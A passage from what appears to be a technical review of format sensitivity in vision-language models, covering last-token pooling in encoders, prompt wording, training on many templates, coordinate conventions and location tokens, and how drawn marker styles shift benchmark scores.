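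Swapping markers may understate how much these positions can influence the model. When the researchers trained small changes to the marker vectors to make Qwen use the wrong source, selectivity fell close to −1. This is closer to an attack than to a format shift, but it shows that what the model computes at the markers can override the obvious differences between an image and text.

### Encoders that depend on the last token

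If a model's output depends only on the last token, a final full stop or line break can matter more than the markers around the image. In *Mind Your Special Tokens!*, Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026) studied vision-language models that developers had converted into encoders. These encoders turn an entire input, image and text together, into one vector instead of writing an answer. A search program can then compare that vector with the vectors of possible answers or documents.

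Because each token can take information only from earlier ones, only the last position can draw on the whole input. Many encoders therefore keep the vector from that position and discard the others, a method known as last-token pooling. The vector also depends on which token is in that position. If most training inputs end with a line break, the model learns to summarize the input at a line break. When an input lacks one at inference, the model has to summarize it at a full stop or the last word, which it did less often in training.

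Musacchio and colleagues tested three released encoders, with 2, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on 37 tasks. All three did best when the text ended with punctuation and a line break. Removing these lowered scores on question answering and retrieval by up to 30 points.

To find the cause, the researchers trained their own encoders from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, some on the original data, in which most inputs end with a line break, and others on the same data without the final line breaks. They also tried two alternatives to plain last-token pooling. One adds a special end-of-sequence token to every input and uses the vector from that token. The other, mean pooling, averages the vectors from all positions, and for this they let each token attend to later tokens too. In another run with plain last-token pooling, they gave each training example one of the three endings at random.

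The table shows the share of visual questions for which the encoder ranked the correct answer first:

| Training inputs | Source of the vector | Tested with punctuation and line break | Tested with punctuation only | Tested with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks kept | Last token of the text | 54.2% | 53.6% | 34.7% |
| Line breaks kept | Added end token | 55.8% | 55.6% | 50.9% |
| Line breaks kept | Mean of all positions | 54.7% | 54.6% | 53.8% |
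| Line breaks removed | Last token of the text | 54.2% | 54.6% | 47.1% |
| Line breaks removed | Added end token | 55.5% | 55.7% | 53.8% |
| Random endings | Last token of the text | 53.0% | 53.3% | 53.2% |

When the training inputs kept their line breaks, plain last-token pooling lost 19.5 points on test inputs that had neither punctuation nor a line break. Training on random endings eliminated this loss, so nearly all of it came from the mismatch between training and test formats rather than from the plain ending being harder. On retrieval, random endings reduced the loss from 20.1 points to 2.6.

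Adding the end token helps because every input then ends with the same token. Musacchio and colleagues conclude that it removes the sensitivity, but their results still show a loss of 4.9 points when training kept the line breaks. This may be because the end token's representation can depend on the characters just before it. The end token gave higher scores than random endings but slightly larger differences between formats.

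Mean pooling lost only 0.9 points, but it depends on letting tokens attend to later tokens. Without that change, and with line breaks removed in training, mean pooling scored only 41 to 46% on visual questions.

Models that write answers also use the vector at the last position to predict the first token of the answer. Their chat template gives them some protection, since it normally ends every prompt with the same tokens.

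### The wording of the instruction

Even with a correct template, users can word and arrange the instruction in many ways. The practice of reporting a range of scores over sampled formats comes from FormatSpread, which Sclar and colleagues introduced for text-only models.

Ismithdeen and colleagues grouped their 61 prompts for vision-language models into 15 categories. Some change only the format, for example by relabeling the answer options, writing the question in JSON or adding spelling mistakes. Others change the instruction by requesting step-by-step reasoning, offering a reward or hinting at an answer.

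Telling the closed models to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes caused their largest average drop, about half of their baseline accuracy. A model that follows this instruction should do worse, so the drop does not show sensitivity to format. Ordinary prompt changes had smaller effects. InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 50.0% on MMStar with the simplest prompt and averaged 43.6% over all prompts, excluding the extremes.

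The eight open models usually did better with short instructions, option letters in parentheses, and clear labels for the question and options. JSON, YAML and poor spelling tended to lower their scores. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were generally robust to these changes. They did better when the prompt allowed reasoning and worse when it allowed only an option letter. This suggests that the open models were more sensitive to the prompt's format than the closed models, which depended more on what the prompt asked for.

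The contrast has exceptions. One of the badly formatted prompts also lowered the closed models' scores. By another measure, the standard deviation of accuracy within each category, the closed models exceeded the study's threshold for high sensitivity in all 15 categories, and the open models in only six. Gemini also scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with the simplest prompt (58.3%) than on average (57.0%), a pattern more typical of open models.

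Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the difference to more extensive training in following instructions. They tested only finished models, so this explanation is unproven. Both closed models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Training on many templates

If models are sensitive to wording because they were trained on too few templates, adding more should help. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*. They wrote 24 sentence patterns with gaps and filled the gaps with synonyms to produce about 15,000 templates with the same meaning. They trained LLaVA-1.5 models on the same 665,000 examples, varying the number of templates from 10 to 15,000.

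For testing, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of five benchmarks. They combined every question with three simple templates, 100 generated ones and 25 handwritten ones that the generator could not produce. Average accuracy peaked at 5,000 templates for the model with 7 billion parameters and at 100 for the model with 13 billion, then declined. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the original models and the best new ones scored:

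| Model | Simple templates | Generated templates | Handwritten templates, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original training | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 templates | 54.1% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| 13B, original training | 54.1% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| 13B, 100 templates | 53.6% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

The gains on unseen templates were 6.0 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger, slightly more than on generated templates. The models therefore did more than memorize the templates in their training data. The smaller model also became steadier. The gap between its best and worst handwritten template fell from an average of 14.0 points to 7.5 on four benchmarks. (The figure for the fifth, BLINK, appears to be a misprint.)

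Training with more templates raised the 7B model's scores on both simple and handwritten templates by at least 4.5 points. The original model scored only one point lower on handwritten templates than on simple ones, so better handling of unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Varied wording seems to have made the training more effective in general.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the best of six template counts using the same test questions. They also trained only one model for each count and size, so the difference between the two peaks could be due to chance.

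Switching from multiple choice to an open question is a larger change than rewording an instruction. In a text-only experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on four such question formats and found that rewriting only some of the training items gave most of the gain from full mixed training. When 30% of the training items appeared in all four formats, GLM4-9B solved 17.0% of test items in every format, compared with 12.1% after the same amount of multiple-choice training and 19.6% after full mixed training. Choosing the items whose accuracy varied most between formats raised the result to 17.8%.

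That method of choosing items did not help consistently. At the same 30%, Llama-3.1-8B did better with randomly chosen items. Model size also matters. A GLM4 model with 32 billion parameters solved 26.0% of items in all four formats without extra training, and 31.1% after training on all of them.

All of these tests used the same four formats as the training. Liu and colleagues also tried BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems, but its questions were multiple choice, true/false or open, all of which were in the training. Full training on the four formats raised GLM4-9B's accuracy there by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. Like the mixed training in *AgroGround*, the experiment shows that training helps with the formats it includes. The evidence for gains on other formats comes from Wang and colleagues' handwritten templates, which change the wording of multiple-choice questions but not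 the kind of answer required.

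## Coordinates and location tokens

Coordinates are easier to misinterpret than a reworded question. The numbers [250, 400, 350, 600] can describe several different regions of the same image, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which one is meant. Vision-language models read coordinates when a user asks about a region and write them when a user asks where something is. In both cases, the model and the surrounding software must use the same convention.

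### Ways to write a region

Most models describe a region as a box with four numbers. Conventions differ in the scale of the numbers and in what the numbers measure. The table shows one box on an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels:

| Convention | The same box |
|---|---|
| Pixels, top-left and bottom-right corners | [480, 432, 672, 648] |
| Pixels, top-left corner plus width and height | [480, 432, 192, 216] |
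| Pixels, center plus width and height | [576, 540, 192, 216] |
| Decimals from 0 to 1, two corners | [0.25, 0.40, 0.35, 0.60] |
| Integers from 0 to 1000, two corners | [250, 400, 350, 600] |
| Pixels of a copy resized to 1288 × 728, two corners | [322, 291, 451, 437] |

All six rows contain the same information apart from rounding. On this image, one step on the 0-to-1000 scale is about 2 pixels horizontally, while one step in a two-place decimal is about 19 pixels, which is enough to make the box around a small object inaccurate.

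Some models use location tokens, which are added to the vocabulary to represent positions. Pix2seq, a 2021 object detector that writes boxes one token at a time, divides the coordinates into bins and has a token for each bin. Microsoft's Kosmos-2 divides the image into a grid of cells and writes a box as two tokens, one for the cell containing the top-left corner and one for the cell containing the bottom-right corner. A language model has seen digits in huge amounts of training text before it is given any images, but it has to learn what new location tokens mean through further training.

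The coordinate convention can change between versions of one model. Qwen2-VL uses integers from 0 to 1000, Qwen2.5-VL uses pixel coordinates in the resized image, and Qwen3-VL uses 0 to 1000 again. A program written for Qwen2.5-VL will therefore misread Qwen3-VL's boxes.

Coordinates in a question also need to be in the format the model expects. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) asked models from five families to name the object in a given region of a photograph, and each family needed its own notation. Kosmos-2 received location tokens, Molmo a single point on a scale of 0 to 100, xGen-MM two corners inside special tags, and LLaVA-OneVision a box in decimals. For Qwen2.5-VL, the main text describes absolute coordinates, but the appendix describes coordinates between 0 and 1. If a model read such decimals as pixels, the region would be less than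 one pixel at the corner of the image.

A misread region in a question is harder to notice than a misread box in an answer, because the model still names an object, which may well be somewhere in the picture. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the object or used the wrong region.

### Three misreadings

Suppose a model that uses the 0-to-1000 scale returns [250, 400, 350, 600] for the image above. To get pixels, a program must multiply the horizontal values by 1.92 and the vertical values by 1.08, which gives [480, 432, 672, 648]. If the program treats the original numbers as pixels, its box ends at x = 350 and the correct box begins at x = 480, so the two don't overlap and their IoU is 0.

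Without conversion, every box on this image has 1/(1.92 × 1.08), or 48%, of its correct area. The IoU of two boxes cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so a perfect model would score zero on a benchmark that requires an IoU of 0.5. The same bug would have no effect on an image of 1000 × 1000 pixels.

Confusing corners with sizes causes a different error. The corner box [100, 100, 300, 200] is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. A program that expects a corner plus width and height will read it as 300 wide and 200 high. The larger box contains the correct one, so the IoU is 20,000/60,000, or 1/3. The error grows with distance from the top-left corner of the image. A box of the same size at [500, 300, 700, 400], misread the same way, would have an IoU of 1/14.

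Resizing can also put coordinates on the wrong scale. If a model receives the 1920 × 1080 image resized to 1288 × 728 and returns coordinates for the resized version, it places the center at (644, 364). The center of the original is (960, 540), so a program that clicks on the model's point without converting it will miss by 316 pixels horizontally and 176 vertically. Multiplying x by 1920/1288 and y by 1080/728 corrects the error.

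This bug can easily go unnoticed in tests on small photographs. Qwen2.5-VL rounds each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels, so a 640 × 480 photograph becomes 644 × 476 and its center moves by only two pixels along each axis. The error becomes serious when preprocessing shrinks a large image, such as a screenshot for a model that operates a computer.

Padding causes smaller shifts. LLaVA-1.5 pads each image to a square before resizing it. With equal padding above and below the 1920 × 1080 image, a point 40% of the way down the original is 44% of the way down the square. In *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) converted all the boxes in their training data to LLaVA's padded convention for this model. They also added coordinate axes as a visual reference. They drew the axes over the image because placing them outside it would misalign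 the coordinates with the annotated boxes.

### Parsing error or missing skill

In all three examples, the model found the right place, but the software read its coordinates in the wrong convention. A fixed formula corrects such errors without retraining, provided the developer knows which convention the model used. If a prompt specifies a convention that the model never learned, the model may still answer in its usual one, in which case the formula works. It may also produce numbers that fit neither convention, which no formula can correct.

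A simple test of whether the parser or the model is causing the errors is to draw shapes at known positions on blank images and ask the model for their bounding boxes. If one formula converts all the model's coordinates into the true ones, the parser is at fault. If the errors vary unpredictably from image to image, the model probably can't use the requested coordinate convention.

Published scores for the same model differ enough that a mismatch in coordinate format seems possible. *IOU-PD* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested many models with the same prompt, parser and method of scaling coordinates. On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with short descriptions of objects to find, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 67.7% of descriptions. *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 85.4% to 92.5%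 for the same model on the different parts of RefCOCO.

A complete failure to convert pixels cannot explain the gap. On a 640 × 480 photograph, a typical size for RefCOCO, reading pixels as 0-to-1000 values limits the IoU to 0.31, so the score would be close to zero. A shared prompt that asks Qwen2.5-VL for an unfamiliar scale might produce a partial loss like this one. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose usual scale is 0 to 1000, scored 91.3% under the shared protocol, while even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored only 70.4%. But Qwen3-VL is also newer, and the prompt wording or image size could matter too. Using one protocol for every model can favor those trained on a similar convention.

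### Training a copy for each convention

To find out whether some conventions are harder than others, Kang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ExpVG*, fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaVA-1.5 for each one. All copies trained on the same 112,370 conversations about locating objects, and each was then tested only in its own convention. The test sets were RefCOCO and two related collections, divided into nine parts. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.5. The average scores over the nine parts are:

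| What the four numbers measure | Decimals from 0 to 1 | Integers from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Top-left corner plus width and height | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Center plus width and height | 73.4% | 73.9% |

Corner pairs had the best average rank in both columns, but scores across the whole table differ by at most 1.3 points, which could partly be due to chance variation between training runs. The amount of training mattered more. With integer corner pairs, repeating examples to make the training set 44% larger raised the score on one part of RefCOCO from 79.4% to 82.7%.

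The experiment fills only the cells of the two-by-two design where the training and test formats match. No copy was tested in another copy's convention, so the experiment cannot measure how much a mismatch lowers scores. But the matched scores are nearly equal, so none of these six conventions is much harder than the others for a model trained on it. If a copy trained on corner pairs did far worse when asked for widths and heights, training it on widths and heights should recover nearly all of the loss.

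Scale made a more consistent difference. Copies trained on coordinates relative to the image size did better than copies trained on absolute coordinates, both with decimals and with integers. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the large values in absolute coordinates, which occur only in large images, so the model trains on few examples of them. Relative coordinates use the same limited range for every image.

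A simpler reason may be that LLaVA-1.5 receives every image at the same size, so the input doesn't show how large the original was. The model has to estimate the scale of the answer, and more training can only improve the estimate. Absolute coordinates may therefore be harder for any model that receives images at a fixed size. Qwen2.5-VL avoids this problem because it outputs coordinates in the pixels of the resized image it receives.

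Kang and colleagues also tested location tokens. They added ten new words, "Loc0" to "Loc9", and used them like digits, so that "Loc1 Loc7" meant position 17. The copy of the model trained on these words did clearly worse than the one trained on ordinary integers. Both notations divide the image equally finely and reuse ten symbols in the same way. The main difference is that the language model had already learned the digits, so this is good evidence that familiar symbols work better.

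As further evidence for the same explanation, the researchers asked Vicuna, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built, to locate an object from a description without an image. It answered in integers. This shows a tendency to use integers, but the comparison with the new words is a better test of whether that tendency affects accuracy.

### Digits and separate tokens

Digits may have another advantage besides familiarity. If a model has a separate token for each of 1,000 positions, the tokens for 323 and 324 have nothing in common, and the model must learn each from its own examples. Written as digits, the two numbers share their first two symbols, so training on one also helps with the other. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Hi-Token* to design a new set of location tokens.

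Each of their tokens encodes a digit, its decimal place and its axis. A horizontal position of 478 becomes three tokens, meaning "horizontal hundreds 4", "horizontal tens 7" and "horizontal ones 8". Two axes, three places and ten digits give 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 location tokens, and each box uses 12 of them. Each coordinate's first token places it within a tenth of the image, and the next two narrow it down.

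In N training boxes, each of the 1,000 separate tokens appears 4N/1000 times on average, while each of the 60 digit tokens appears 12N/60 times, which is 50 times as often. With 80,000 boxes, the median separate token appeared 272 times and the median digit token 14,472 times.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each notation, with the same 80,000 examples from RefCOCO. They then gave the copy with separate tokens another chance, adjusting its learning rate, training schedule and initial token values. Each copy answered in its own notation:

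| Notation | Average IoU | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate tokens, same settings | 58.3% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| 1,000 separate tokens, extra tuning | 68.5% | 74.0% | 26.3% |
| 60 digit tokens | 72.4% | 79.0% | 31.7% |

The digit tokens did best, but the extra tuning narrowed their 14.1-point lead in average IoU by 10.2 points. Much of the disadvantage of separate tokens therefore came from training settings that didn't suit them. The digit tokens' lead also varied between models. At the strictest threshold, with the same settings for both notations, it was 9.0 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 2.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B.

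Separate tokens can work well with enough training. Rex-Omni, which also has 1,000 of them, was trained on 22 million examples from several tasks. On RefCOCO, 31.1% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.95, almost the same share as with digit tokens after training on 80,000 examples. Rex-Omni's training differs in other ways too, but the result suggests that separate tokens need more examples and are not inherently less precise.

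Even digit tokens need a fair amount of training. With 30,000 examples instead of 80,000, only 5.4% of boxes reached an IoU of 0.95. Zhu and colleagues then trained both versions further with a reward for boxes that overlap the true one. Both versions then found about 93% of objects at the 0.5 threshold, but at 0.95 the version trained on 30,000 examples scored 6.5% and the other 33.4%. The reward taught the model to find the right object but did not make up for too little earlier training in writing exact positions.

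It is unclear why the digit tokens do better than the separate ones. They differ in vocabulary size, in their order from coarse to fine, and in having different symbols for each axis, and the experiments do not isolate these effects. The main comparison also includes no model fine-tuned on ordinary digits, which similarly let training on one number help with others. It supports reusable symbols over separate ones, but it doesn't show that new digit tokens are better than the digits a model already knows. The ten new words in *ExpVG* were also reusable, and they did worse than ordinary digits.

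Coordinates written as digits have their own weakness at round numbers, where neighboring positions such as 399 and 400 can share no digits. In the final model, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95 was 2.4 percentage points lower near multiples of 100 than elsewhere. Some of those boxes lie at the edge of the image, which may explain part of the drop. There was no drop near multiples of ten.

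Ordinary training handles such errors badly because it compares tokens rather than distances. Writing 400 for 399 gets all three digits wrong, while writing 899 for 399 gets only one wrong, although the second error is 500 times as large. Models still seem to learn something about distance. In Kang and colleagues' integer model, closer numbers generally had more similar internal vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

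### Tokens for places in a grid

Ren and colleagues criticize digit strings for being long and for describing a two-dimensional position as a sequence. Tokens for bins along one axis have a related problem, since a small change in one token does not correspond to a smooth movement across the image. Their alternative, GETok, divides the image into 32 × 32 cells and gives each cell its own token, much as Kosmos-2 does.

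GETok adds ten correction tokens to its 1,024 cell tokens, which gives about the precision of a 64 × 64 grid without the 4,096 tokens that grid would need. The model first outputs cell tokens and then corrects the points they mark. One correction token leaves a point where it is, eight move it one step in different directions, and the last deletes it.

The researchers trained GETok from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared it with the digit-based original on RefCOCO and the two related collections:

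| Notation | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| Grid tokens | 87.8% | 71.8% |
| Grid tokens with corrections | 88.2% | 72.8% |

GETok's gains over digits are less than two points. GETok was also trained on a large mixture of tasks that included grounding, so if the baseline is the model as released, some of the gain may come from this extra training. GETok had a clearer advantage in tracing road lanes, with an F1 score of 0.58 compared with 0.48 for a method that writes coordinates. A curved lane needs many points, so a notation with one token per point may help more there than it does for boxes.

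At the 0.8 threshold, a 32 × 32 grid with corrections scored 72.6%, while a full 64 × 64 grid scored 71.2%. This result fits the argument for reusable symbols better than the argument for grids. The corrections work the same way in every cell, so the model can learn them from every example, whereas most of the 4,096 tokens in the finer grid would appear far less often.

Questions can also use grid tokens to refer to a region of the image. On a private set of driving scenes, a model that received these tokens correctly named the color of traffic signs 83.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a conventional visual prompt.

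### Sentences and tuples

The text around the numbers can also affect their accuracy. In *Exploring Primitive Visual Measurement Understanding and the Role of Output Format*, Yadav, Liu and Qi (2025) generated 20,000 pictures of colored shapes and fine-tuned six models to list each shape with its color, position and rotation. They trained one copy of each model to write full sentences, such as "A magenta rectangle is located in the Q3 quadrant, centered at coordinates (−73, −64)", and another to write tuples, which are compact lists of labeled values similar to JSON. They tested each copy in the format it had learned.

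The table shows the error in the position of the shapes' centers on a 224 × 224 canvas. The familiar pictures resemble those in training, while the new ones have more shapes, more overlaps and different rotations.

| Model | Familiar pictures, tuples | Familiar pictures, sentences | New pictures, tuples | New pictures, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
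| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 40.0 | 22.5 | 64.9 | 36.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 41.6 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9 | 51.2 | 66.4 | 50.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 89.5 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 89.6 | 97.4 | 81.6 | 90.3 |

Sentences reduced the error for every model except the smallest. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this is because sentences are closer to the text language models are first trained on. If so, this is another effect of familiarity, and it persists after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples.

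The two formats may differ in more than style, however. In the published example, the sentence version begins with the total number of shapes, which the tuple version lacks. Counting the shapes first might help the model list them. The scoring could also favor one format, because it matches predicted shapes to real ones by comparing their text descriptions. A wrong match would produce a large position error even if the coordinates were right.

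Using sentences instead of tuples reduced the error of both MiniCPM models by roughly the same proportion on familiar and new pictures, so it did not make them especially robust to new pictures. When the shapes were twice as large as in training, the error for MiniCPM-V 2.6 was high in both formats, at 98.1 with tuples and 80.7 with sentences.

A test on photographs of plants gives better evidence of robustness. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-V 2.6 to count leaves and locate their centers. On photographs like those in training, the typical counting error was 1.2 leaves with sentences and 1.3 with tuples. On the photographs that differed most from the training data, it rose to 3.0 with sentences and 6.3 with tuples. Pairing errors cannot affect a leaf count, so the scoring method doesn't explain this gap.

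## Markers drawn on the image

A user can avoid coordinate conventions by drawing on the picture and asking about "the red box" or "point A" instead of giving four numbers. This is called visual prompting, and the dot, box, arrow or number drawn on the picture is a visual marker. Markers also vary in format, including their shape, color, size and the position of any label. *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes early evidence that models trained on web images respond to a red circle around an object, so the picture doesn't need to be cropped.

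Set-of-mark prompting labels many regions of an image, usually with numbers, and the question and answer refer to the regions by these labels. *Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) shows how to convert a question that uses colored rectangles to this format. The original question is whether the numbers "within the red rectangle and within the purple rectangle" are the same. The converted version replaces the rectangles with a 0 and a 1 printed on the two objects, and refers to the numbers "in 0 and in 1". The labels and the content are both digits, which could confuse a model.

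Not all early models could use such marks. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023), which introduced the method, found that only GPT-4V could link its answers to marked regions. *LLaVA-Grounding* (2023) fine-tuned the language part of its model specifically to support numbered marks.

### Sixteen other ways to mark a point

BLINK is a benchmark of visual tasks that people solve at a glance. Its relative-depth questions mark two points and ask which is closer to the camera. Its semantic-correspondence questions mark a point in one picture, for example on a cat's ear, and ask which marked point in a second picture lies on the same part. The markers are inconsistent in color (red or white) and label position (above the circle or to its right).

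*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such details matter. It introduces VPBench, which has the same two tasks and about ten times as many questions as BLINK. The default marker is a small red circle with a label above it. Sixteen alternatives change the marker's color, shape or circle size, or the label's size, position or characters. The paper tests nine models, GPT-4o from 2024 and eight from 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma 3-4B.

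Changing only the marker style shifted accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions. It also changed how the models ranked. On relative depth, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with blue ones. No style was best or worst for every model.

For semantic correspondence, the published changes from the default marker give these averages:

| Change to the marker | Average change over nine models | Models that did worse | Largest loss |
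|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller label text | −4.8 points | 7 | −17.1 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Label to the right | −3.0 | 9 | −4.4 (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) |
| Label to the left | −2.8 | 7 | −6.0 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Larger label text | −2.6 | 8 | −5.1 (GPT-4.1) |
| Blue | −1.6 | 8 | −4.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Green | −0.6 | 5 | −2.3 (InternVL3-8B) |
| Yellow | −0.4 | 6 | −1.7 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Largest circle | +1.3 | 1 | −0.6 (GPT-4.1) |

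Feng and colleagues report that marker size and label position generally affected relative depth scores more than marker color or shape did. On the correspondence task, the label mattered most. Even the largest circle changed scores little, about as much as a new color did, whereas smaller label text dropped Llama 4 Scout from third place to sixth.

Rankings on BLINK itself are even easier to change because the benchmark is so small. On relative depth, InternVL3-8B scored 76.5% with the default marker and ranked fourth. Square markers lowered it to 63.5% and eighth place, while larger label text raised it to 77.6% and third place, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/85, so the test apparently had 85 questions. InternVL3-8B therefore gave 11 fewer correct answers with square markers and one more with larger text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one fewer with larger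 text, and those two answers reversed the models' order.

### The paired bootstrap and the ratio R

A paired bootstrap tests whether a difference in accuracy between two markers could be due to the particular questions in the test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right with the default marker. With a blue marker, it gets 15 of those 60 wrong and 9 of the other 40 right, so its score falls to 54. A program draws 100 questions at random from the same 100, allowing repeats, computes the difference in accuracy on that draw, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw uses the same questions for both markers, so a draw with many easy questions raises both scores.

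In this example, the middle 95% of the differences runs from about −3.5 to 15.5 points. The range includes zero, so the six-point drop could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the range would be about 3 to 9 points, which excludes zero.

Feng and colleagues found that at least one marker produced a significant difference for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model completely insensitive to markers would still have a 56% chance of showing at least one significant difference in 16 independent tests at the 95% level. But chance cannot plausibly explain losses as large as Llama 4 Scout's 17.1 points on a test of about 1,000 questions.

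The researchers also define a ratio:

R = average over markers of Var(difference in accuracy) / Var(accuracy with the default marker)

Both variances are measured across the random draws. Feng and colleagues interpret an R of 1 or more as meaning that a new marker disturbs accuracy at least as much as a new sample of questions does. For a single marker, however, the ratio simplifies to

R = (f − d²) / (a(1 − a))

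where f is the flip rate, d the difference in accuracy and a the accuracy with the default marker. The number of questions cancels out. The formula gives these values for a model with 60% accuracy and a flip rate of 24%:

| Correct answers lost, per 100 questions | Correct answers gained | Change in accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | −6 points | 0.985 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0 | −24 points | 0.76 |

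R is highest for the marker that leaves accuracy unchanged and lowest for the one that reduces accuracy most, so it is better read as a measure of how many answers flip than of how much accuracy falls. Like the flip rate, it also includes any random variation in the answers.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. At quality settings above 70, people can hardly see the difference. Feng and colleagues tested the nine models with their default setting and with qualities of 70, 80 and 90. Rankings on BLINK's relative-depth task changed considerably, even for closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MME, a general benchmark without markers, only one pair of models swapped ranks.

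The researchers suggest that marked tasks require finer visual detail, so small changes in pixels matter more. The size of the test may also explain the effect. *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, a blog post about the study by Feng, Lian and colleagues, reports that the changes in rank caused by compression "decrease a lot" on a larger dataset. The researchers discovered the effect by accident, when colleagues' machines gave different results for the same test with random sampling turned off. The machines differed in their low-level graphics code as well as their JPEG settings.

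How much a score varies also depends on the model's accuracy. On 100 questions, the standard deviation due to the choice of questions is 4.9 points for a model that gets 60% right and 3.0 points for one that gets 90% right. In a separate test, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from each benchmark, and scores varied more on VPBench than on MME. Models usually score higher on general benchmarks such as MME, which would explain at least part of this difference. Comparing flip rates on equally large sets of questions, with and without markers, would show whether compression does more harm to marked images.

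### Familiar markers and visible markers

One possible reason that marker style matters is format mismatch. Feng and colleagues suggest that some models are overfitted to red, BLINK's usual color, because red markers were common in their training data or in the benchmark itself. Another possible reason is that some markers are hard to see or cover something important.

The evidence that models prefer red markers on the correspondence task is weak. Switching to blue lowered the scores of eight of the nine models, but green and yellow had little effect on average. If a model's answers flip on 20% of 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 3 points, and only one of the 27 color changes shifted a score by more than that. A preference for red would also not explain why blue did worse than green and yellow. Blue may have done worse because it stands out less against some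 backgrounds.

Visibility explains some of the larger effects better. Small labels are hard to read, though the two Gemini models lost nothing when the text shrank and may read small text better. The largest circle helped eight of the nine models, so being easy to find seems to have mattered more than covering some of the image. Larger label text hurt eight models, perhaps because it covered part of the object or a nearby marker.

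The effect of moving the label sideways is harder to explain this way, because the text is just as legible. The models may have learned to look for labels above a point. A label beside a point could also be easier to match to the wrong marker.

Visibility cannot explain every result for older models either. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, on RefCOCO. On one part of RefCOCO, accuracy was 38.7% with the thinnest red circle, 32.2% at twice that thickness, 37.4% at four times and 36.3% at eight times. This dip and recovery would be surprising if thickness mattered only because a thicker circle is easier to see and covers more of the image.

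*VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from VPBench, tested 28 models with 355 marker variants. These included a "contrast" color, which is whichever of red, green and blue stands out most from the background. Of the 19 models whose best marker is listed, eight did best with the contrast color, six with red, three with blue and two with green. Contrast's lead supports visibility as an explanation, but red's lead among the fixed colors could reflect familiarity. With 355 variants to choose from, chance could also have strongly influenced which one scored best for each model.

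Models averaged 87.5% on questions about boxes and 67.2% on questions about points. People scored about 91% on points, so the points were large and clear enough for a person to use. They could still be hard for models, especially if an image encoder loses small details.

Xu and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt that described the marker. The pictures stayed the same, so any improvement came from the words:

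| Model and marker | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B, filled mask | 50.8% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3-78B, point | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| InternVL3-78B, box | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, filled mask | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, point | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, box | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between markers to how often each type occurs in training data. For masks, vocabulary is probably also part of the reason. Some questions ask whether there is a mask in the image, and a model without the description could easily look for something worn on a face. Much of the apparent difficulty of masks therefore came from the wording, which one extra sentence could fix.

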